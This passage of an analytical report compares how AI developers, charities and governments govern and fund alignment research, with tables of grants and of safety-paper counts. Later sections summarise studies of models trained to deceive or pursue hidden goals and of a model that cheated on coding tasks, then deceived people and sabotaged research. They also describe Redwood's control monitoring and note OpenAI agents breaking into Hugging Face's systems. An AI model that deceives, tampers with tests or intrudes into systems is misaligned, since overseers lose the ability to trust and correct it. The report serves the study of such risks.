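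In September 2026, about a month before that deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, so he can judge technical work that most directors cannot. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He and Kolter can warn their fellow directors, but those who sit on both boards may outvote them when the Foundation decides whom to appoint or dismiss.

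### Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet and Meta have nothing similar. At both companies, the founders hold most of a class of shares with ten votes each, while the public buys shares with one vote or, at Alphabet, sometimes none. Mark Zuckerberg can elect every director of Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have nearly the same power at Alphabet if they vote together. Google DeepMind has no outside trustees of its own.

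Their charters have no safety purpose either, only standard wording that allows the company to carry on any lawful business. Google did promise more in its 2004 IPO prospectus, which displayed the motto "Don't Be Evil", but ABC News notes that the words were not legally binding. A purpose in a charter at least gives directors a legal reason to act on it later, whereas a sentence in a prospectus describes what managers intend at the time.

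Meta's other shareholders could do little to stop Zuckerberg from giving a tenth of the company's computing power to alignment research, and no clause in the charter would stop him from closing every alignment project. Anthropic's founders have similar control over the general vote, but they fill only three of the seven board seats.

Founder control is also weak evidence of how much a company cares about safety, because founders like having multiple share classes whatever their companies sell. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's count that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share.

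### State laboratories

A government can change a state laboratory's mandate much more easily than Anthropic can change its trust, as Britain and the United States both showed in 2025. Britain's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the department for science and technology. Its stated mission was to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced models, do basic safety research and share its findings. It relied on developers for access to their models and could not stop a company from releasing one.

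In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government also created a team within the institute to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

The Labour government made this change seven months after taking office the previous July, with no election in between. Days before the announcement, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. British ministers may have wanted to stay close to the new American administration, though they presented the new name as the next step in their own policy.

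Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change with its new name. Ministers narrowed the scope of safety research overall but spent more on alignment. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that began with £15 million.

In the United States, priorities changed with the administration. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the federal standards agency. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025. WIRED reported that by March, NIST had sent its outside research partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" in models.

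In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It continued to test companies' models under voluntary agreements, with a focus on national security risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign regulation of American technology that the administration considered burdensome. That last task has nothing to do with alignment, and it gives the center a reason to take the industry's side.

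Some alignment research survived under other names. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration called on DARPA, the defence research agency, to work with the center on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), methods for controlling AI systems, and robustness. The project descriptions show a shift towards security that was more modest than the collapse suggested by searching government documents only for the word "safety".

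The American case supports the claim that a state owner's priorities can change with the government, and the British case shows that they can also change without an election. Two countries are too few to separate the effect of new leaders from that of a wider shift, since many companies also began to talk less about safety and more about competition. In 2025 neither institute had its own statute, so a single minister could change its name and tasks.

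China has a different kind of state laboratory. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, backed by the city government, trains its own family of models, called Intern. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a risk framework that set "red lines" for dangerous abilities. The laboratory therefore both builds models and writes rules for them, as a company does.

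Researchers at the Shanghai laboratory have also proposed the AI-45° Law, which holds that capability and safety should advance together, along the diagonal of a graph that plots one against the other. Nobody can use this laboratory to study a change of governing party, because China has not had one since 1949. The laboratory's priorities could still shift with the party's plans, and outsiders might find it hard to learn why.

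### No guaranteed minimum for alignment research

None of these arrangements is known to guarantee alignment research a minimum amount of money, staff or computing power. Anthropic's share classes distribute votes and profits, and its public benefit purpose sets no amount. OpenAI's conditions concern directors' duties, appointments, notice to the authorities and the power to halt a release. Alphabet's and Meta's charters do not mention alignment research. The British and American institutes depend on budgets that ministers or legislators can cut. The 45-degree line cannot work as a requirement until someone finds a common unit for measuring capability and safety.

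Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company. They were worth about $75 billion at the closing price of $88.91 on the second day of trading. The fund is for public benefit in general, so giving away its shares would not necessarily add researchers to Anthropic's alignment team.

A binding minimum for alignment research would be hard to write. Suppose a charter reserved 10% of a developer's computing power for it. Managers under pressure could count the training that makes a chatbot polite, or the filters that block rude words, and meet the target without studying whether a more capable model would deceive its testers. An auditor would need technical knowledge to challenge them. This is another case of incomplete contracts, since a rule can fix the quantity of research more easily than its quality. The lack of a minimum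 is therefore weak evidence that a developer doesn't care about alignment, but it leaves new leaders free to spend less on it.

The power to halt a release could indirectly set a minimum for alignment research. If OpenAI's safety committee refused to approve a model until researchers had explained why it tampered with its tests, the company would have to fund that research or give up the launch. This would help research on models that are nearly ready to sell, but it would do little for research on systems that nobody has built yet, because there is no release to halt.

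### Whether anyone would use these powers

Critics doubt that the people with these powers would use them against the company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of charity tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for the many people who sit on both of OpenAI's boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". At Anthropic, the founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier calls the selection of trustees a gamble on their character, and thinks the founders' role in it could either protect the mission or weaken the trustees' independence.

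Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who is sceptical of mission guardians in general, doubts that using the powers would help. He told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". The episode is an imperfect test of his view, because an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety. But it shows that a legal right to dismiss an executive can fail if staff threaten to leave with him.

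Defenders can point out that OpenAI's directors now have stronger legal duties than they did in 2023. A director who put profit first on a safety question would now break an explicit rule. Attorneys general can also enforce the conditions they set and are entitled to advance notice of major governance changes. Bracy, though a critic, reports that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. Aprill thinks the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have limited the nonprofit mainly to handing out grants.

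PBC status can also help directors who already want to resist a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter, which was so high that the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it. A PBC's directors could have weighed other interests. The same protection would let Anthropic's directors turn down a high offer from a buyer who planned to close the company's alignment teams, but it would not require them to.

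Anthropic defends its founders' control by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of these seven people, but their control makes the company's priorities depend on their judgment, as Meta's depend on Zuckerberg's. Anthropic does have the trust as a check, which Meta lacks. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, to sound like a normal company. If so, a reader who judged Anthropic by its legal documents alone would underestimate its commitment to safety.

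OpenAI is under more outside supervision than Anthropic because it has a charity at the top, which attorneys general oversee, and Anthropic does not. But officials can act only on what they find out, and Aprill observes that companies do not have to publish much about how they govern themselves. The attorneys general would hear in advance about a change to OpenAI's charter, but probably not about a decision to move twenty people from long-term alignment research to the next product.

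## Where the money and computing power go

Each developer's leaders decide how much to spend on alignment research, with no guaranteed minimum, and most don't disclose the figure. Charities and governments usually announce their grants, so outsiders know much more about these fairly small sums than about companies' in-house spending, which is probably much larger.

### What companies disclose

American accounting rules require a listed company to report its total spending on research and development, but not to break it down by subject. Alphabet reported $49.3 billion for 2024 and Meta $43.9 billion, and neither gave a separate figure for safety research. Meta publishes the losses of Reality Labs, its virtual-reality business, because it runs it as a division with its own sales. Alignment research has no sales, so spending on it is counted only in the total.

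SpaceX and Anthropic came under the same rules when they went public in 2026, and those rules did not require either company to publish an alignment budget. Anthropic's shareholders could propose that it publish one, but the founders control the vote on such proposals.

Companies' own "safety" figures can be a misleading measure of alignment research. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in January 2024 that Meta had invested more than $20 billion in safety and security since 2016 and had around 40,000 people working on it. He was talking about Facebook and Instagram, where this work is largely removing harmful posts and protecting children. Ranking developers by such figures would put Meta far ahead of every other developer, even though this spending has almost nothing to do with alignment.

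Data on staff numbers are also incomplete. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 16 people there worked on the safety of highly capable AI, down from about 30. OpenAI had well over a thousand employees by then, so by his estimate the share was below 2%. Google DeepMind's alignment researchers wrote in the same month that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, but they did not give a head count.

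Grants to outside researchers are easier to trace. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several philanthropic donors, and it has a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Thinking Machines Lab, a privately held developer, offers safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). Google, Microsoft and Meta also pay for fellowships or academic research, but Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes much of this as work on AI in general, "responsible AI" or reliability. All of these sums are too small to show much about a company's priorities.

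### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for alignment research. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company. The team's goal was to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and to do so within four years. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to this effort.

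The team needed so much computing power because it planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, check that the system could be trusted, and then run it on a huge scale to solve the rest of the alignment problem. Each step involved training and testing large models.

The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, for example, the promised amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. OpenAI also did not say how it would spread the promised computing power over the four years. The team might receive 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the last year.

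OpenAI fell far short on any of these readings, according to a Fortune investigation by Jeremy Kahn in May 2024. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%, and that executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. A former member of the team gave TechCrunch a similar account. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

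In July 2024, after five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. The original announcement concerned the alignment of superintelligent AI, whereas "safety efforts" could include filters that stop a chatbot from helping with a crime. OpenAI could therefore keep the second promise without keeping the first. It published no measure for either, so outsiders could not check whether it had kept them.

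Most of the evidence that OpenAI broke its promise comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have been angry with the company. But several of them gave the same account, Leike's complaint was on the record, and OpenAI could have answered with figures. There is strong evidence that the team received much less than it expected, but weaker evidence of how much less.

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI when it made the pledge, and Sutskever sat on that board until November 2023. Nonprofit control and the cap on investors' profits had not secured the promised computing power by the time OpenAI closed the team in May 2024. This suggests that nonprofit control is not enough to protect alignment research from commercial pressure. It does not show that an ordinary company would have done better, since no listed developer is known to have made a comparable promise.

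Alignment researchers compete most directly with product teams for computing power. A developer that raises more money can hire for both, but a chip that is running an alignment experiment cannot serve paying customers at the same time. When chips are scarce, the cost of an alignment project includes the income the developer gives up.

### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors, has assets worth far more than any alignment programme has needed. A tax filing valued its interests in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest American charity by estimated assets. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares. The foundation had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025,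 according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

Very little of the OpenAI Foundation's money reached alignment researchers in 2025. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that $40.5 million of this went to 208 community groups across the United States. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, an entry in a database of funders, lists alignment research awards of $950,000 each to the University of California, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon University in 2025. These two awards total $1.9 million, which is more than the roughly $500,000 left over, so Kindora may date grants differently from the Foundation.

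Grants grew quickly in 2026. In March, Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, promised at least $1 billion over the following year for life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". Part of that money would count towards an earlier $25 billion commitment, which covers only curing diseases and AI resilience. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The main announcements were these:

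| Announced in 2026 | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April | Using AI against Alzheimer's disease | $100 million |
| May | Jobs and the economy | $250 million |
| June | AI resilience: biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people | More than $130 million |
| September | Public health data | More than $125 million |
| October | 163 community nonprofits | $50 million |

AI resilience accounts for about a fifth of the $655 million in the table. The Foundation has not said how much of that is for model safety. An even split among the four resilience areas would give model safety about $33 million, or 5% of the total. Alignment research would receive less, because the model safety programme also pays for independent testing and industry standards.

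The programme was also slow to start. In the summer of 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was still advertising for a "founding grantmaker" to run it (*Program Officer, AI Model Safety*), though it had already announced hundreds of millions of dollars for other causes.

The small share for alignment was partly a deliberate choice. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the early OpenAI team thought making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving alignment, but that the Foundation now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle". He told Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, that "there is no way to align fire." On this view, society has to prepare for the effects of AI as it did for fire and electricity, with building codes and fire brigades.

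The Foundation has a reasonable argument for spending elsewhere. AI companies already put substantial resources into model safety, as Zaremba points out, so a charity might do more good by paying for pandemic defences that no company would fund. But this holds only if companies fund the right alignment research. If they concentrate on work that improves their products, as economic theory predicts, donors will still need to fund research on the long-term questions.

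The OpenAI Foundation could afford both. It counts as a public charity, so it is exempt from the American law that requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year, which for the Foundation would be more than $8 billion. The restructuring settlement does require it to staff and resource its Safety and Security Committee properly. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the settlement's first year, questions whether it has done so.

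### Donors outside the companies

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has funded alignment research for about a decade. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. The topics included models that fake good behaviour during tests, the internal workings of models, and theoretical work with no obvious product.

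It also gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use an AI model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A company would have little reason to fund such a group between incidents, since the group sells nothing and may have to criticise the company that brings it in.

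Coefficient Giving looks for this kind of gap through *Project Tailwind*, which invites people to found organisations that take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". As Arrow's argument roughly predicts, a funder outside the profit system pays for research whose benefits a company could not keep.

But the OpenAI Foundation is also a nonprofit, and it spends most of its money on other things. Nonprofit status does not determine which good cause a charity chooses. Coefficient Giving's priorities reflect its leaders' long-standing concern about catastrophic risks from AI, so its record is weak evidence for what nonprofits do in general.

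Anthropic's shareholders may soon become donors on a similar scale. The company pledged 5% of its stock to its Public Benefit Fund, and ABC News reported that the co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Olson (2026) predicts in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI will create the largest charitable organisations in the world. Some of this money will probably reach alignment researchers because many of the shareholders care about alignment, but neither pledge reserves any of it for alignment research.

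If Anthropic's fund of roughly $75 billion gave away 5% each year and put a tenth of that into alignment research, the field would gain about $375 million annually.

### Government programmes

Britain spends the most on this kind of work of any government that publishes figures. It gave the AI Security Institute's predecessor £100 million in 2023, and the institute has since reported a budget of about £66 million ($88 million) a year. That budget covers everything the institute does, including tests of whether models could help criminals build weapons. Britain's research agency ARIA separately set aside £59 million over several years for Safeguarded AI, a programme that looks for mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely.

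The institute's Alignment Project funds only alignment research. Its funding had grown to more than £27 million by early 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round funded 60 projects in eight countries, according to Particle.news's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The institute pays outside researchers, so it does not have to invent the new methods itself and avoids the weakness that Hart and colleagues see in state management.

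American spending is smaller and more scattered. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, about a ninth of the British institute's annual budget. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, opened a $20 million programme on safe machine learning in 2023, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The European Commission's AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million in 2025 for help testing models for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. These contracts support enforcement of the EU's AI law more than research into new alignment methods.

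China has no comparable published total. Its counterpart to the British and American institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing universities and laboratories. These institutions pay for alignment work from their general research budgets, much as companies do. A low figure for China would therefore show only that outsiders cannot separate alignment spending from other research spending.

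State ownership also does not determine how much a government spends. The United States gave its institute much less than Britain gave its own, despite having a far larger economy and most of the leading developers. American officials may have expected the companies to pay for the research.

### The figures on one scale

The table converts the main sums to dollars at about $1.34 to the pound, the rate that applied to OpenAI's British grant. The sums cover different periods, and not all of them are money spent.

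| Item | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | Assets, for any charitable purpose within its mission |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion | Shares, for any public benefit |
| OpenAI Foundation, eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | Approved grants, not all paid |
| OpenAI's cyberdefence programme | $1 billion | A pledge of tools, training and technical help |
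| UK AI Security Institute | $88 million a year | Whole budget, including testing and misuse |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | $79 million | Research over several years |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call | $40 million | Planned grants for technical safety research |
| UK Alignment Project | More than $36 million | Alignment research, with state and private money |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | Safety research since 2023, with company and private money |
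| US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Up to $10 million | Whole budget |
| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | Alignment research by outsiders |
| Companies' own alignment teams | Unknown | Salaries and computing power |

OpenAI appears near both the top and the bottom of the table, depending on what counts as safety spending. It pledged $1 billion to protect essential services from cyber-attacks, more than 130 times its gift to the Alignment Project, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). OpenAI ranks above every government in the table if cyberdefence is included, but below Britain and Coefficient Giving if only grants for outside alignment research count. Part of the larger pledge consists of OpenAI's own AI tools, and hospitals or water companies that learn to use them may later become customers.

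Size also matters. EconoTimes put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, or $7.5 million about every 80 minutes.

Including salaries and computing power would probably reverse the ranking again. A developer that employs 100 alignment researchers at $1 million each, which is plausible at current pay, spends more on them than Britain spends on its whole institute. Computing power could add far more. Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in a single year, mostly for computing power. If alignment researchers used 1% of that, their share would be worth about $700 million, or eight times the British institute's budget.

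Companies therefore likely spend more in-house than charities and governments combined, even though the table gives no figure for it. But much of that spending could go to work like Project A from the earlier example, training a model to follow instructions, which any owner would pay for. A smaller grant for research like Project B might add more, because nobody would do that work without it. Companies don't publish a breakdown by topic, so outsiders can't tell how much of each kind they fund.

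### Donors whose wealth depends on AI shares

Much of the independent money comes from people who got rich from the AI developers they want others to study. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Only Anthropic has done so. Berger's figure covers all causes, but Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, expects a large sum to go to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies.

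The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case, because nearly all its wealth is in one company. If OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $17 billion, roughly 17 times what it approved in grants over eight months. If its directors delayed a dangerous model, they would risk money for Alzheimer's research. They could reduce this conflict by selling some of the Foundation's shares and buying other assets, since their power over the company does not depend on its 26% stake.

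Other donors have weaker versions of the same conflict. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, also gave money to the AI Safety Fund. Coefficient Giving has promised future proceeds from its AI investments to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient Giving therefore has a reason, though a charitable one, to want the share price to rise, because the gains would pay for more nets.

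Funders reply that they can make grants at arm's length, with no say over who receives the money. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project works this way. The British institute chooses the projects, and OpenAI promised that its contribution would not affect the choice. Business Today (2026) reported that a separate charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the money. OpenAI justified the gift by arguing that the field needs independent researchers who try different approaches from its own.

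This protects a researcher from interference once the money has arrived, but it offers less protection when the grant runs out, because the donor can decline to renew it. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, so its withdrawal would hurt the programme without ending it. A researcher funded entirely by one company has more reason to avoid embarrassing it.

The conflict can also work in the opposite direction, because a donor whose wealth is in Anthropic shares loses nothing when a grantee finds a fault in an OpenAI model, and might gain. The greater danger is probably that researchers play down findings that would hurt all AI companies, such as evidence that nobody should build a more powerful model yet. Governments don't depend on share prices in the same way, but they want tax revenue and investment from the industry.

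## What each kind of developer publishes

Alignment budgets are mostly secret, but anyone can read the papers developers publish. Several researchers have counted these papers and found that the totals differ widely between developers, but not according to who owns the developer.

### Safety papers by company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts company research since 2023 that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. The count includes interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, but not work on making models more capable or reducing everyday factual errors. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute extended it through May 2026.

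| Developer | Ownership for most of the period | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private PBC | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a public company | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | Private, under a nonprofit's control | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | Public company | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a public company | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
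| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | Private | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Companies with the same legal form can publish very different amounts of safety research. Google DeepMind and Meta both belong to rich public companies whose founders hold extra votes, yet Google DeepMind published more than four times as many papers as Meta. The private companies differ even more, from 46 papers at Anthropic to none at xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral.

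The founders' original aims fit the table better. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* says that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for starting Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and these three top the table. DeepMind is still near the top more than a decade after Google bought it in 2014. Selection would produce this pattern, but DeepMind's position also suggests that a research culture can survive for a long time inside a public company.

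A developer with no counted safety papers can still contribute to safety research. DeepSeek, Z.ai (a Chinese developer) and Mistral let anyone download the weights (the numbers that training produces) of many of their models, so outsiders can examine how the models work internally. DeepSeek also releases copies saved partway through training, which the Future of Life Institute considers useful for outside research. Anthropic and OpenAI publish many more safety papers but don't release the weights of their leading models.

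### Which topics companies choose

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the best fit among eleven topics. The figures are now out of date, but the analysis explains why a company might prefer one topic to another.

The analysis covers three incentives for companies to do safety research. The research can improve a company's reputation with customers and potential staff, help it comply with regulation, and make its models more useful. The third incentive is the product co-benefit, b in the funding rule. Delaney and colleagues left out the values of founders and staff because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of topic and thought companies might become more profit-driven as the stakes grew.

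| Topic | Share of papers | Likely effect on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (training models on people's judgments) | 39% | Much more helpful answers |
| Interpretability | 24% | Indirect, since developers can more easily improve what they understand |
| Robustness | 13% | Customers can use the model where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous properties) | 11% | Some lessons about raising capabilities |
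| Power-seeking | 4% | Could make models worse at pursuing goals |
| Honesty | 4% | More reliable answers |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI with stronger guarantees) | 3% | Little benefit soon, and perhaps weaker models |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 3% | Little, apart from wider use |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1% | Little, because the models are simple |
| Multi-agent safety (risks when AI systems interact) | 0% | Agents that work together better |

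The remaining topic, control, also had no papers.

These shares roughly fit the prediction that companies favour research that also improves their products, since the topic that helps products most has the most papers. But the human feedback category includes work like both Project A and Project B. One method in the category made chatbots far more helpful. Another, called debate, has two AI systems argue while a person judges, and might help people supervise models that know more than they do. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that would bring benefits soon.

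Interpretability fits the prediction less well. Its commercial benefit is indirect, yet it accounts for almost a quarter of the papers. Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may be the reason. The large share of interpretability work may therefore partly reflect Anthropic's preferences rather than those of companies in general.

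### Models trained to misbehave

A model organism of misalignment is an AI model that researchers deliberately train to behave badly, much as biologists study a disease by giving it to mice. In a well-known January 2024 study, Anthropic trained models to deceive and found that they generally kept deceiving after standard safety training. This kind of research lets people test a safety method on a model they know is misaligned.

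Delaney and colleagues thought companies had little reason to do more research on model organisms, which are AI models deliberately given flaws such as deception so that researchers can study them. News that a company had built a deceptive model might alarm the public. The results could encourage regulation, and in a lawsuit they could help prove that the company knew about a danger. The models are also too simple to teach a company much about improving its products. Delaney and colleagues therefore predicted that research on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design might progress slowly without money from governments, charities or universities.

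For model organisms, this forecast was too pessimistic. In March 2025 Anthropic described a model it had trained to pursue a hidden goal, and asked teams of researchers to discover it. It later released an open copy of the experiment for outsiders. In June 2025 OpenAI published a study of models that learned to give bad advice in one narrow field and then misbehaved in others. That November Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to deceive people and sabotage research.

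Work on model organisms continued in 2026. The Future of Life Institute lists the subject among the topics of Anthropic's fellowship for outside researchers, and among the topics that staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supervise at MATS, a nonprofit training programme. The companies probably don't mean to neglect a subject they are recruiting people to study.

One possible reason is that the commercial incentive changed. By 2025 many customers were paying for AI models that write code, and a model that tampers with its tests is a bad product. Research on why models cheat was therefore more commercially useful than in 2024. Another possibility is that the values Delaney and colleagues left out did matter. Commercial incentives alone don't explain why xAI, which also sells a coding model, has no papers in the institute's count.

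It is hard to say how much of this research companies now do. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 survey of three leading conferences, used a language model to sort 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics and found only five on model organisms. Another 34 were on scheming and deception, a topic that overlaps with model organisms. The survey also missed anything that companies posted only on their own websites, where much of this work appears.

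There is less evidence about the rest of the forecast. The conference survey found 45 papers on multi-agent safety but did not separate company papers from university papers within each topic. Britain's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the sort of outside funding that Delaney and colleagues thought safety by design would need.

### Companies compared with universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to help identify 1,178 that dealt with safety or reliability. This broad category includes bias and copyright as well as alignment.

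Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among those institutions, a method called fractional authorship. If a paper has two authors at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at MIT, OpenAI receives half the credit and each university a quarter. Giving each institution full credit would count the paper three times.

With credit divided this way, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Universities still published more on the subject, about 430 papers against 240, because they published more than twice as much overall. But other researchers cited the average company paper on generative AI 78 times, compared with 22 times for the average university paper.

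Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and problems, such as hospitals, finance, misinformation, addictive design and copyright. Only 4% of company papers contained any. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation, compared with 8 from companies. They blame commercial incentives, since a company that documents how its product hurts people may help them sue it. They also blame a belief, common among alignment researchers, that the greatest danger comes from the model itself rather than from how businesses use it.

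The universities' figure, however, was only 6%. Universities have no AI product to protect, but they also lack the companies' records of how people use AI products. Limited access to data could therefore partly explain the small number of papers on real-world harm, and a nonprofit without users would face the same obstacle.

### Why shares can mislead

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke measured how each developer's output changed over time. Finke collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's website and 86 from Anthropic's, along with 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of papers, then had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The share of safety work rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. Finke concluded that someone who looked only at recent output might rank the two companies equally.

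The Future of Life Institute's totals show the opposite trend, with Anthropic's safety papers rising from 11 in 2024 to 20 in 2025 and OpenAI's falling from 12 to 9. Both results can be right, because Anthropic's share would fall if its other posts increased faster than its safety research. Finke similarly suggests that Anthropic's product researchers may simply have become more vocal.

Readers also pointed out that Finke's program covered Anthropic's main research page but missed its separate alignment blog, which has many safety posts that appear nowhere else. They added that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers the share of its work that counts as safety research. Finke also warned that the margins of error for the companies overlapped or nearly did.

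The most serious objection is that companies seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a secretive developer completes 20 safety projects and 180 others, and publishes all the safety work but only 20 of the others. Half of its papers are about safety, though safety was a tenth of its research. A more open developer that completes 30 safety projects and 170 others, and publishes everything, looks far less devoted to safety because only 15% of its papers are about it, even though it did more safety research.

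This could also explain the gap between 16% and 12% in the study by Strauss and colleagues. Universities publish most of what they finish, so the companies' share may be higher only because they hold back more of their other work.

### Nonprofits and state laboratories

Economic theory predicts that nonprofits will study a wider range of questions, including ones further from any product. Redwood Research's work on control, the safe use of AI models that may be misaligned, fits this prediction well. In one of Redwood's methods, a powerful model that isn't fully trusted writes code, and a weaker but trusted model checks it for hidden weaknesses. Delaney and colleagues cite the paper in which Redwood and its co-authors set out the approach, but could find no company papers on the subject at the time. The companies later took up the idea, and by 2026 control was among the topics on which Anthropic,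 OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff supervised outside researchers.

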